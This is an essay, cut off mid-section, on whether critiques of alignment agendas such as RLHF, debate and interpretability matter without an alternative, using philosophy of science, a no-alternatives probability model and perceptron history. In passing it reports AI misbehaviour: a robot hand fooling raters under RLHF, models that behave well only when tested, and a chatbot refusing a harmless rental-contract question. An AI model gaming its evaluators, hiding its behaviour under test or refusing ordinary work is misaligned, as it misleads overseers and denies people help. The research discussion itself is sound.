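# Critique Without an Alternative: Judging Alignment Research Agendas When No Replacement Is on Offer

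## The question and the agendas it is asked about

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and keep doing so once the systems are too capable for people to check their work. The field does not yet agree that any method would achieve this for a system far more capable than its makers. There are many objections to the existing methods, many of them from people who have nothing better to propose. Researchers disagree about what such an objection should change: what people believe about the method, who works on it, who funds it, or only whether anyone trusts it with something important.

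A conversation from early September 2021 shows the difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to write about alignment, took questions from anonymous guests in a chat room. The transcript appeared as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities). One guest asked how he would reallocate the field's researchers if he were their dictator. His first reply was "I don't know." When a guest asked for more direction on where to put effort, he asked what other people were supposed to do "when I'm not sure what to try there myself". The guest suggested that he might at least foresee dead ends that others did not, and he said that he foresaw "a whole lot" of them.

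Someone who works on one of those supposed dead ends can ask Yudkowsky for his argument. She can also tell him that she will continue until he names a better agenda. If she has to work on something, the lack of an alternative gives her some reason to continue, but it is no evidence about whether her agenda is a dead end.

A research agenda is a line of work with a stated goal, a set of methods and an argument for why the methods could reach the goal. In alignment it usually also has a theory of impact, an argument that success would reduce the risk from AI. A critique without an alternative is an objection to an agenda from someone who proposes no other way to reach the same goal. A critique still counts as one without an alternative if the critic's only proposal is that companies stop building more powerful systems, because that is not a proposal for aligning those systems.

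### Three agendas

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the most widely used method. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to work on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), called it "today's primary alignment technique". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. People compare a model's outputs, typically two replies to the same message, and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, often with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The method is appealing because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one in a formula. But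 it trains models to produce what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. Casper and colleagues recall an experiment with a robotic hand whose human raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object itself, because the raters could not tell the difference.

Debate is a proposal for training AI systems when people can no longer judge their answers unaided. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. The hope is that honesty wins, because a false argument must have a flaw somewhere, and an honest opponent can point the judge to that step without making the judge follow all the others. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 29 June 2026,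 Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, said that current models manage only a few turns of such an exchange before their accuracy decays, whereas human debaters can go on for hours.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Training produces these computations by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network performs well, so no programmer has to write or understand them. Researchers record the network's internal activity as it handles an input and look for patterns that represent a concept or carry out a step of a task. They then alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. One hope is that these tools could expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, which behavioural tests alone might miss. Whether the tools can ever do this reliably is disputed.

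### Four questions in one

"What would you do instead?" sounds like a single question, but it runs several together.

Whether the objection is true matters for acceptance, which is the judgement that an approach works. Its truth doesn't depend on the critic's other ideas. If raters cannot see depth in a flat image, that remains true even if nobody has thought of a better way to train a robotic hand.

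Pursuit is the judgement that an approach is worth working on. People often pursue approaches they do not accept, and research would be impossible otherwise. Alternatives become relevant when judging pursuit, because a researcher who leaves one agenda will spend her time on something else.

Whether the agenda should get the next grant is a narrower question, because an agenda can deserve pursuit and already have all the money it can use well. Irving made the same kind of argument about people when he told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments, because the companies already have a lot of them and each additional one adds less. He added that it would probably be bad if all of them left.

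Reliance means basing a real decision on the approach, such as releasing a system because it passed a certain test. How good the approach must be for this depends on what happens if it fails. The lack of a better test does not make a poor one good enough.

Suppose a company has a lie detector for its chatbot, a small program that reads the chatbot's internal activity and flags statements the chatbot has represented as false. An outsider who has no idea how to build a better detector tests this one by planting a hundred lies in English and a hundred in Finnish. It catches ninety of the English lies and forty of the Finnish ones.

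- Her objection is true, and anyone can rerun the test.
- The detector is still worth working on, since the gap between the languages is a clue to what it really picks up, and a student could look into that in a few months.
- A charity with money to give should probably spend it elsewhere, because the company will pay for that student anyway.
- As for reliance, the company can reasonably use the detector to decide which English conversations a human reviewer reads first. It should not release a new chatbot on the strength of the detector alone.

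A defender who met the outsider's result with "then build a better one" would have addressed none of this.

### Kinds of objection

How far an objection should move any of these judgements also depends on what the critic has actually shown.

A proof of impossibility settles the most, within its assumptions. If the method and the goal are as the proof defines them, more effort will not help, and defenders have to change one or the other. Such a proof is easy to confuse with the lack of a proof that a method works. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that the proposed ways of supervising superhuman systems would succeed. That is a reason for doubt, but it leaves open that one of them would. Casper and colleagues make a less strict distinction among the problems of RLHF, calling a problem tractable if better practice could deal with it and fundamental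 if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Careless mistakes by raters are tractable, for example, while raters' inability to evaluate very hard tasks, even with unlimited time, is fundamental. These classifications are expert judgements rather than theorems, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are marginal.

A failed experiment is weaker evidence than a proof but harder to dismiss than an opinion. Irving gave an example from DeepMind in about 2022. His team had a model called Sparrow that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still answered questions decently, but it would also write horribly racist poems. Irving sees this as evidence against a plan he has heard at AI companies for years, which is to train a model on good behaviour and expect the goodness to carry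 over as the model grows. Reed objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a much stronger one would surely understand that the rule covered poems too. Irving allowed that generalisation may improve with capability, but he thought the companies were relying on it too heavily. He had recently asked Claude Fable, a 2026 model from Anthropic, a mundane question about his rental contract, and it had refused to answer, as though he were planning a cyberattack. Neither anecdote is much evidence about superintelligence. People nearly always end up arguing about how far a failed experiment's result extends, and one more experiment on today's models may not settle that.

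Other critics object that an agenda has no path from its work to its goal. Nate Soares expects a system's capabilities to generalise abruptly at some point, while its alignment generalises much less well. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he reviewed a number of current proposals and thought most of them did not address this difficulty. An objection of this sort can be correct even if a project meets all its targets, because meeting them may bring the goal no closer. Critics have made the same complaint about interpretability. The standard reply is that nobody can describe the uses of a discovery before making it, but that applies to all basic research, so it is not a reason to favour one line of research over another.

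Some alignment work may do harm by succeeding. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at that stage, since simpler training by imitation worked nearly as well. A commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which he credited mostly to RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The disagreement depends on what companies would have done without RLHF, which nobody observed. The commenter's objection is unusual because it doesn't require a replacement. If he is right, simply stopping the work would have been an improvement.

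Finally, an agenda can make real progress but too slowly. Resolution's founders wrote that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by then. This kind of objection is only as good as its forecast. Irving's central estimate is two to three years, though he concedes that it could be ten and hopes it is.

### The null option

A comparison between agendas leaves out the null option, which is to pursue none of them, unless somebody adds it. A funder that takes the null option leaves the money unspent, and a company that takes it does not build the system that the alignment work was supposed to make safe.

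Yudkowsky described the reasoning that leaves out the null option as a syllogism: "something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done". He was criticizing a guest's suggestion of stirring up public fear of AI research, because he saw no path from it to a good ending. "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" he asked. He offered no research plan of his own, but he was entitled to reject a plan for delay partly because it did not lead all the way to success. The null option also has drawbacks and can fail, so choosing it requires an argument, as choosing any other option does.

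Who can choose to hold back also varies. A funder can keep her money without asking anyone. If a company declines to build a system, a competitor may build it anyway, which Yudkowsky expected to happen between three months and two years later. Irving, asked when AI development should slow down, answered "Now". He thought it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough. He thought the loss would be bearable because the economy has barely begun to use existing models. He admitted that stronger models would do more good, but said he would still choose to slow down.

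This matters more in alignment than in most sciences because alignment may have a deadline. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, the philosophers best known for holding that scientists keep a troubled theory until a better one comes along, wrote about fields that could wait. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed in an aether that carried light waves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the aether as an example of bad collective judgement that the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 later corrected. The paper argues that alignment lacks this kind of correction. If researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, the company may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

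Others think there is more room for error. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. The same article quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment has turned out less difficult than people feared, since developers can get it wrong repeatedly, survive and learn from each failure. He does not expect any single new model to give its owner a decisive advantage. If they are right, it is sensible to keep a flawed method while looking for a better one, much as it was in physics. However, the reassuring record comes from models whose work people can still mostly check, so it provides no evidence about the later stage that worries Irving, when people can no longer do so.

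Alignment also differs from physics in that it may have no workable solution. Some account of light is correct, whether or not anyone has found it, but there is no guarantee that a way to align a superintelligence exists that is affordable and ready in time. Resolution's founders say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, so they are spreading their effort over several. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways a research programme can fall short: researchers may find no solution and know it, or they may believe in an unsound one. People who know they have no solution can still choose not to build the system, but people who trust an unsound one will see no reason to hold back. A critic with no replacement to offer can still make people aware that they have no solution, provided the objection is correct and they listen.

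## What philosophers of science say about rejecting a theory with no successor

A researcher who answers a critic with "what would you do instead?" can cite Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos for support. They drew their conclusions from how physicists, chemists and astronomers gave up major theories, and some of their reasons depend on features of physics that AI alignment lacks.

### Why scientists keep a troubled theory

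A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is what the researchers in a mature field share: a main theory, methods and instruments, and the model solutions from which students learn the field. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) claimed that the decision to reject one paradigm is "always simultaneously the decision to accept another". He knew of no episode in the history of science in which scientists had dropped a paradigm merely because it disagreed with nature. He also thought that every paradigm disagrees with nature somewhere, so if disagreement were reason enough for rejection, scientists would have to reject every paradigm.

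One of his examples was the moon. The point in its orbit closest to the earth shifts slowly, and Newton's calculation gave only half the shift that astronomers observed. The best mathematical physicists in Europe failed to resolve the discrepancy for sixty years. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics and the law could stand. Physicists were just as patient about a discrepancy in Mercury's motion, but there the theory was at fault, and only Einstein's general relativity removed the discrepancy. The two problems looked much alike before they were solved, which is a good reason not to drop a successful theory over a discrepancy.

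Scientists had reason to be patient with Newton's theory because it had gotten a great deal right. The lack of an alternative is a weaker reason to keep a method that has no comparable successes. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, reads Kuhn as saying that scientists are justified in sticking to a paradigm only while the evidence supports it well and no better alternative is available.

Kuhn also argued that once a field has had its first paradigm, nobody can do research without one, because the paradigm supplies the problems and the standards for solving them. On his view, someone who rejects it and puts nothing in its place has therefore left science, and her former colleagues will see her as "the carpenter who blames his tools". The claim that she has left science is partly true by definition. Kuhn seems to have accepted that, since he wrote that scientists could not reject a paradigm over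 mere anomalies "and still remain scientists". But someone who has left science in this sense may still be right that the paradigm is bad.

Kuhn thought a crisis could end in three ways, which is more than the slogan suggests. The old methods may solve the problem after all, a new paradigm may win, or scientists may conclude that nobody can solve the problem with the means they have, label it, and leave it for a later generation with better tools. He regarded shelving a problem like this as a normal way for a crisis to end. Physicists lose very little by doing so, but the equivalent in alignment is the null option of leaving the most capable systems unbuilt, which gives up much more.

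People can also lose all confidence in a paradigm before they have a new one, and keep working. Kuhn quotes a letter that the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote in the months before Werner Heisenberg's first paper on the new quantum mechanics. Pauli complained that physics was terribly confused and wished he had been "a movie comedian or something of the sort". Less than five months later, Heisenberg's work had restored his "hope and joy in life".

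### Rejections without a successor

Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, thought that Kuhn's claim was false and that almost nobody had argued for it properly. He traced it to a point usually credited to the physicist Pierre Duhem. A theory yields a prediction only in combination with many other assumptions, about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, something in the combination must be false, but we can't tell which part by logic alone. Kline accepted that no experiment can therefore refute a theory conclusively, but he saw no reason why rejection should need conclusive refutation. He thought that if the other assumptions are extremely probable, a reasonable person can decide that the theory is false without having another to believe.

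His most detailed case is about the thin dark lines that appear in the spectrum of sunlight where colours are missing. In the 1830s the Scottish scientist David Brewster thought that gases in the sun's atmosphere absorbed the missing colours. James Forbes, an Edinburgh physicist, reasoned that light from the edge of the sun's disc passes through more of that atmosphere than light from the centre, so it should show more and broader lines. He checked during an eclipse in 1836 and found no difference. Other scientists agreed that the absorption theory had failed. Brewster repeated the work and agreed too, adding that nobody had a satisfactory account of the lines.

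Kline conceded that Kuhn could dismiss this case, since Brewster's idea was a single hypothesis and Kuhn was talking about something larger, so he added two bigger cases. Newton showed that the accepted laws of refraction predicted a round image from a prism, but the real image was oblong, and better measurements would not remove the discrepancy. James Clerk Maxwell found that the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, gave wrong values for how some gases take up heat. He tried more and more complicated internal structures for the molecules, then tried to prove that no structure would work. He concluded that the theory was mistaken and beyond repair, and was discouraged that he had no idea what would turn out to be correct.

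These episodes show that scientists do reject theories with nothing to put in their place, but the rejected theory sometimes turns out to be broadly right. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff explained the dark lines as absorption in the sun's atmosphere. Brewster had been right in outline, and Forbes's expectation about the edge of the disc had rested on a false assumption. Kinetic theory survived as well. Maxwell had correctly seen that something had to go, but the fault was in classical mechanics, which he had taken for granted, and quantum mechanics eventually corrected it. A critic who proves that an alignment method cannot work may be in the same position as Maxwell. The proof can be sound, and the solution can still be to give up an assumption that nobody has thought to question.

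Even the Copernican revolution, one of Kuhn's main examples, can be used as evidence against his claim that rejecting a theory coincides with accepting another. Copernicus complained that the astronomers of his day had put their system together like an artist who takes hands, feet and head from different models, producing a "monster rather than man". Kuhn himself remarks that in this case considerable time passed between the first awareness of breakdown and the new theory. On one reading, Copernicus first rejected the old astronomy because its principles taken together led to absurdity, which is a different complaint from a failed prediction, and then looked for a replacement. Rejection and acceptance can coincide, as Kuhn says, when a new theory turns up without anyone looking for it, but someone who looks for a new theory because the old one is hopeless has already rejected the old one.

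Kuhn could answer that Copernicus had lost faith in the theory but not yet renounced it. The dispute is then largely about what "reject" means. Kline uses it to mean believing that a theory is false and beyond repair, which still allows people to use the theory, as engineers use Newton's mechanics, while Kuhn uses it to mean no longer working with the theory. Evidence alone can end belief in a theory, as it did for Maxwell, but it is much less likely to end the theory's use, because people who stop using one theory need another to calculate with.

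### Bad programmes and their funders

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, also separated refuting a theory from rejecting it. He distinguished two positions in Karl Popper's writings and objected that the cruder one, naive falsificationism, equates refutation with rejection. Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory of gravity, he wrote, but only Einstein's theory made physicists reject it. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, a posthumous collection, Lakatos (1978) later narrowed the term "falsified" to theories with a rival that meets three conditions. The rival must predict new facts that the old theory made improbable or ruled out, explain everything the old theory had successfully explained, and have some of its new predictions confirmed by experiment. He added in a footnote that a refutation without an alternative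 shows "nothing but the poverty of our imagination", meaning that nobody had yet thought of an assumption that would save the theory.

The rest of Lakatos's work is more useful to critics than the footnote, which on its own sounds like a ban on criticism without an alternative. He thought the unit to judge was a research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions their defenders will not give up. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which the defenders revise whenever something goes wrong. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the laws of motion and checks for atmospheric distortion or an unknown planet pulling on it. All programmes make such revisions, so making them is not a fault. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and observation confirms some of those predictions, and degenerating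 if its revisions only explain away what has already gone wrong.

Lakatos's favourite example of patience rewarded came from chemistry. In the nineteenth century, followers of William Prout held that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. The Proutians kept their core claim and questioned an assumption in the protective belt, suggesting that what chemists called pure chlorine was not pure. They were right, in a sense that nobody could have stated then, since chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which ordinary chemical methods do not separate.

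An outsider can easily apply this test without a detector of her own to, for example, the chatbot lie detector that did much worse in Finnish than in English. Its hard core is the assumption that a chatbot's internal activity reveals which statements it represents as false. Suppose the developers respond by adding Finnish examples to the training data. If the detector then does well on Finnish but as badly as before on Hungarian, they have only fixed one case. Suppose instead they find that the old detector had been tracking English sentence structure, correct for that, and predict good results in ten languages they have not tried. If the prediction holds, they have learned something from the failure.

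Paul Feyerabend, a friend and persistent critic of Lakatos, thought Lakatos's standard for judging research programmes was useless for deciding whether to abandon one. He argued that a programme that looks degenerate may be at the start of a long advance, so the standard has force only with a time limit. Lakatos set none, and Feyerabend called standards without one "verbal ornaments". Whenever somebody proposes to give up on a programme, a defender can ask "why not wait a bit longer?" That is sometimes a good question, since much of the AI field gave up on neural networks for years before they succeeded.

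Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do. A scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, as long as she doesn't deny its poor public record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, so long as the player doesn't deceive herself about the risk. But he expected that such people would mostly have to carry on in private, because editors of scientific journals should refuse their papers, and "Research foundations, too, should refuse money."

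Lakatos held that a theory is falsified only when a better one is available, but he allowed funders to withdraw from a research programme because of its record alone. He would therefore let a foundation act on criticism from someone with no alternative, provided the criticism showed that the programme's revisions had stopped predicting anything, even though the programme's defenders might quote him against such a critic.

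Lakatos's answer does not fully meet Feyerabend's objection, though. Funders still have no time limit to apply, and all Lakatos offered them was common sense, with a right of appeal. His two pieces of advice also conflict, because a programme without money or journals is unlikely to make the comeback that was his reason for leaving scientists free to continue. This may not matter much in a cheap theoretical field, where someone can keep working in her spare time, but refusing money may end a programme that needs large computers.

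A further gap is that a programme may stand still for reasons that are nobody's fault. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category for these, next to the progressive and the degenerating. He has fundamental physics in mind, where some theories make predictions that no affordable experiment could reach. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

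- it has gone without empirical progress for so long that its own researchers see this as a problem;
- it has no promising rival at present;
- the obstacle is a limit on what people can test or work out, and not a wrong prediction or a faulty method;
- the field thinks the problem too important to abandon.

A stagnant programme is judged neither good nor bad. Branahl admits that he cannot supply the missing time limit either ("Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins"), and he leaves each discipline to judge how long a programme may stagnate.

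This category would excuse less in alignment research than researchers may hope. The final test of their methods would need a system far more capable than people, which nobody can yet study, and that looks like the kind of external limit Branahl means. But researchers can test most alignment methods on existing models, and failure there counts against a method. Branahl also doesn't count a programme as stagnant when it has plenty of unexplained data and no theory to fit them, because researchers can always change the theory or drop it. His last condition should also worry funders, because he lists financial support and a new generation of active researchers among the signs that a programme is too valuable to abandon. A foundation's grant could therefore become part of the case for its next one.

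### What rivals are good for

Feyerabend thought that some faults in a theory can't be detected until someone has a rival theory. This is a better argument for alternatives than the claim that critics owe them. His best-known example is Brownian motion, the constant movement of tiny grains in water. Botanists and physicists had watched it for decades without seeing that it conflicted with the second law of thermodynamics. As physicists then understood the law, a fluid at an even temperature could not keep moving anything around. Nobody could have shown the conflict by measuring the heat that a single grain exchanged with the water. Physicists needed kinetic theory, a rival account of heat, to recognize the motion as an anomaly. Einstein used that theory in 1905 to calculate how far the grains should drift, and Jean Perrin's measurements agreed.

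Feyerabend claimed that rivals are indispensable in some cases but, as Kline notes, never said that they always are. Kline adds that Feyerabend saw a further use for them, since a good rival also explains exactly where the old theory went wrong. So a field with a single approach should expect to know less about that approach's faults than it would like, and to hear fewer objections than the approach deserves. This is a reason to fund alternatives before the main approach is in visible trouble, but not to discount an objection that someone has established without one, as the outsider did in finding the detector's weakness with only two hundred planted lies.

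Larry Laudan based his account on comparison, writing in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that every evaluation of a theory must be relative to its competitors. Kline, who quotes the passage, found no argument for this claim in the book. Laudan's more lasting contribution was to separate accepting a theory from pursuing it, with a different standard for each. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems overall, but they may pursue one that has solved few if it is solving new ones faster than its rivals. In his example, John Dalton's atomic theory attracted chemists in the early nineteenth century more for its promise than for its achievements.

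This resolves much of the disagreement between Kuhn and his critics. Schindler mentions an interpretation on which Kuhn's whole account is about rational pursuit. On that reading, his claim that researchers seldom stop working within a framework until they have another is plausible, but it has little bearing on whether they should believe the framework. Philosophers have built mathematical models for the further problem of how a whole community should divide its effort among several lines of pursuit.

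Laudan's comparisons are useful for deciding which option to pursue, but not for deciding whether the leading option is good enough to rely on, because even the best one available may be inadequate.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen criticized a common way of reasoning, in which scientists compare the available explanations of some evidence and conclude that the best one is probably true. This conclusion follows only if the truth is probably among the explanations they compared. Otherwise, the winner may only be the best of a bad lot. Kyle Stanford added that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence equally well and were later accepted. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford against the charge that this worry is a distraction and argues that it reveals something deep about science.

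Physicists sometimes treat a failed search for alternatives as evidence for the theory they have. For decades they were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find something like the Higgs particle, largely because nobody had found another workable way to account for the existing data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) showed that this reasoning can be valid.

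Dawid and colleagues assume that a theory has an unknown number of rivals, meaning other theories that would satisfy the same requirements and fit the same data but make different predictions. If there are few rivals, a search for them is more likely to fail, and the theory in hand is more likely to be right because scientists had fewer ways to pick wrongly. A failed search is therefore evidence that rivals are few, which in turn is evidence for the theory. The argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that once the number of rivals is known, the outcome of the search carries no further information about whether the theory is right. The second is that the number of rivals does not depend on how hard the problem is to work on. Given these assumptions, and provided that at least some difference in the number of rivals changes both the chance that the search fails and the chance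 that the theory is right, they prove that a failed search always raises the probability of the theory. The proof even allows for infinitely many rivals, as long as nobody is certain that there are infinitely many.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the rivals are either few or many, with probability 0.5 each. If they are few, the theory succeeds with probability 0.4, and if they are many, with probability 0.1. Before any search, the chance of success is the average, 0.25. A search finds nothing with probability 0.8 if rivals are few and 0.2 if they are many, so half of all searches find nothing. When one does, the probability that rivals are few rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of success becomes

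0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The proof by Dawid and colleagues generalises a simple product. In the two-case example, the probability that the theory succeeds and the search fails exceeds what it would be if the two were unrelated by

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.045.

Dividing this by 0.5, the chance that the search finds nothing, gives the rise of 0.09. The result is positive because both brackets are positive. With more than two possible numbers of rivals, there is one such product for every pair of numbers, and the assumptions guarantee that none of these products is negative.

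Nine percentage points is a modest gain, and the failed search also supports the conclusion that the problem may be too hard for the people working on it. Suppose the problem is either easy or hard, again with probability 0.5 each. If it is hard, a search always finds nothing when rivals are few, and finds nothing 40 per cent of the time when they are many. If it is easy, a search finds nothing 60 per cent of the time when rivals are few, and always finds one when they are many. These figures average out to the 0.8 and 0.2 used above, so the theory's probability still rises from 0.25 to 0.34. But the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which is a slightly larger proportional gain. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this possibility weakens the argument. Anyone who uses the argument has to show that the failed search supports the theory more than it supports the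 problem's difficulty, which they call hard to prove in general.

*Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument: an empiricist note* maintains that the proof behind the no alternatives argument begs the question, since it can persuade only people who already accept that something other than empirical evidence can confirm a theory. Tushar Menon objects that the confirmation the argument provides is significant only if one implausibly tunes the initial probabilities for the number of rival theories. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* answers that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

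Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating how many rivals a theory has from the record of similar theories. If a field has repeatedly found theories that went on to predict correctly, it probably did not have many wrong ones to choose from. Particle physics has such a record, but alignment has no record at all with systems more capable than their makers, so its researchers have to take their initial probabilities from somewhere else.

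They should also ask how hard anyone has looked. Dawid and colleagues have in mind a long search by people making considerable efforts. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that whether rivals remain undiscovered depends crucially on social and historical factors, such as how scientific communities are organised. An absence of rivals means little in a young field where most people trained in the same few places and work on the same few methods. They may have found no alternative because they were all working on the existing approach.

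### When nothing need work

The no-alternatives argument goes wrong for a deeper reason when people apply it to engineering. An engineering problem may have no workable solution, and any list of the possibilities has to include this.

Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to no approach to a problem working, 0.2 to there being few rivals, and 0.2 to there being many, with the other numbers as before. If no approach works, a search finds nothing with probability 0.9 and finds something that merely looks promising with probability 0.1.

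| Possibility | Probability before the search | Chance that the method works | Chance that a search finds nothing | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approach works | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Few rivals | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Many rivals | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The empty search lowers the method's chance of working from 0.10 to about 0.092. The old argument still holds on the assumption that something works, since the method's chance then rises from 0.25 to 0.34. But the probability that anything works drops from 0.40 to 0.27, which more than cancels the gain. With these numbers, an empty search helps the method only if the initial probability that nothing works is below 0.45. People who disagree about that probability can therefore reasonably respond to the same failed search in opposite ways, with optimists about alignment becoming more confident in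 the method and pessimists less.

Another assumption, that more rivals make success less likely, can fail in engineering. Rival theories exclude one another, so the more there are, the less likely it is that scientists have found the right one. But several engineering methods can all work. If twenty bridge designs would all stand up, the problem is probably easy, and the twenty-first has a good chance too. In such a case, many workable rivals would raise the chance that the method in hand works, and an empty search would lower it. Suppose the two success rates in the first example were swapped, so that the method works with probability 0.1 if rivals are few and 0.4 if they are many. The same empty search would then lower its chance from 0.25 to 0.16, even without considering the possibility that nothing works.

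Kuhn's claim also applies poorly, at least as a rule about building things. An astronomer needs a theory to predict an eclipse, and a flawed one will often predict it well enough, but an engineer with no sound design can decline to build. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines. It offered inventors no other source of free power and did not need to, because having no such machine was better than paying for one that could not run.

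Lakatos's advice about risk also assumes that the person taking the risk bears most of the loss. A chemist who staked her career on Prout's idea might waste her working life, and she was free to take that risk knowingly. Someone who works on a doubtful alignment method takes a similar risk and has the same freedom. But a company that releases a powerful system in reliance on that method also puts other people at risk, and being honest about the odds does not mean those people have consented.

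## Perceptrons: a proven limit and no method to get past it

AI research had a dispute of this kind long before anyone worked on alignment. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book of theorems about what the simplest learning machines of the day could not do. The obvious remedy was a network with more layers, but nobody had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert did not offer one. Work on such networks dwindled, then revived in the 1980s. People who tell the story now usually fault the critics. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, called their remark about larger networks "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology".

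### How a perceptron learns

Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory and the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the perceptron, presented it to the press in July 1958. In a computer simulation, it correctly distinguished squares on the left from squares on the right in 97 out of 100 trials. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

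*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first version of the perceptron machine, which had a grid of 400 sensors, 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed connections. Each output unit multiplied every incoming signal by a number called a weight, added the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Only these weights could change, so researchers today would call the perceptron a single-layer network.

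Suppose an output unit receives signals x₁, x₂ and so on, each either 0 or 1, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on and a threshold θ. It fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ.

A trainer shows the machine a pattern and compares its answer with the right one. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, every weight whose signal was 1 goes up by a fixed step and the threshold goes down by the same step. If it fired when it should have stayed silent, the changes go the other way. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights gets all the patterns right, this training will find one after a finite number of corrections, a result known as the perceptron convergence theorem. The result is impressive for such a simple rule, but it doesn't apply if no such setting exists.

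### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

A unit with two inputs can easily learn "and", which requires it to fire only when both inputs are 1. Weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 will do. Exclusive-or requires it to fire when exactly one input is 1. That puts four conditions on the two weights and the threshold:

| x₁ | x₂ | Should the unit fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ θ |
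| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition means θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four, and training cannot find one.

Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its signal to the output has a weight of −2. The two direct inputs have weights of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. The output fires when one input is active, because the total is 1, but not when both are, because the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

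This was already known in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. He added that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

### What the book proved and what it guessed

The exclusive-or proof applies to a unit that receives its two inputs separately. An association unit that takes input from both can do part of the work in advance, so Minsky and Papert (1969) asked in *Perceptrons* how much of the picture the association units need as input. If one of them can take input from the whole picture, it can solve the whole problem itself, and the rest of the perceptron adds nothing.

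A perceptron can detect whether a figure is convex using units that each take input from only three points. But to detect whether the number of active points is odd or even, which is exclusive-or extended to many inputs, it needs at least one unit that takes input from every point on the grid. To detect whether a figure is all in one piece on a 100 by 100 grid, it needs units that each take input from many hundreds of points.

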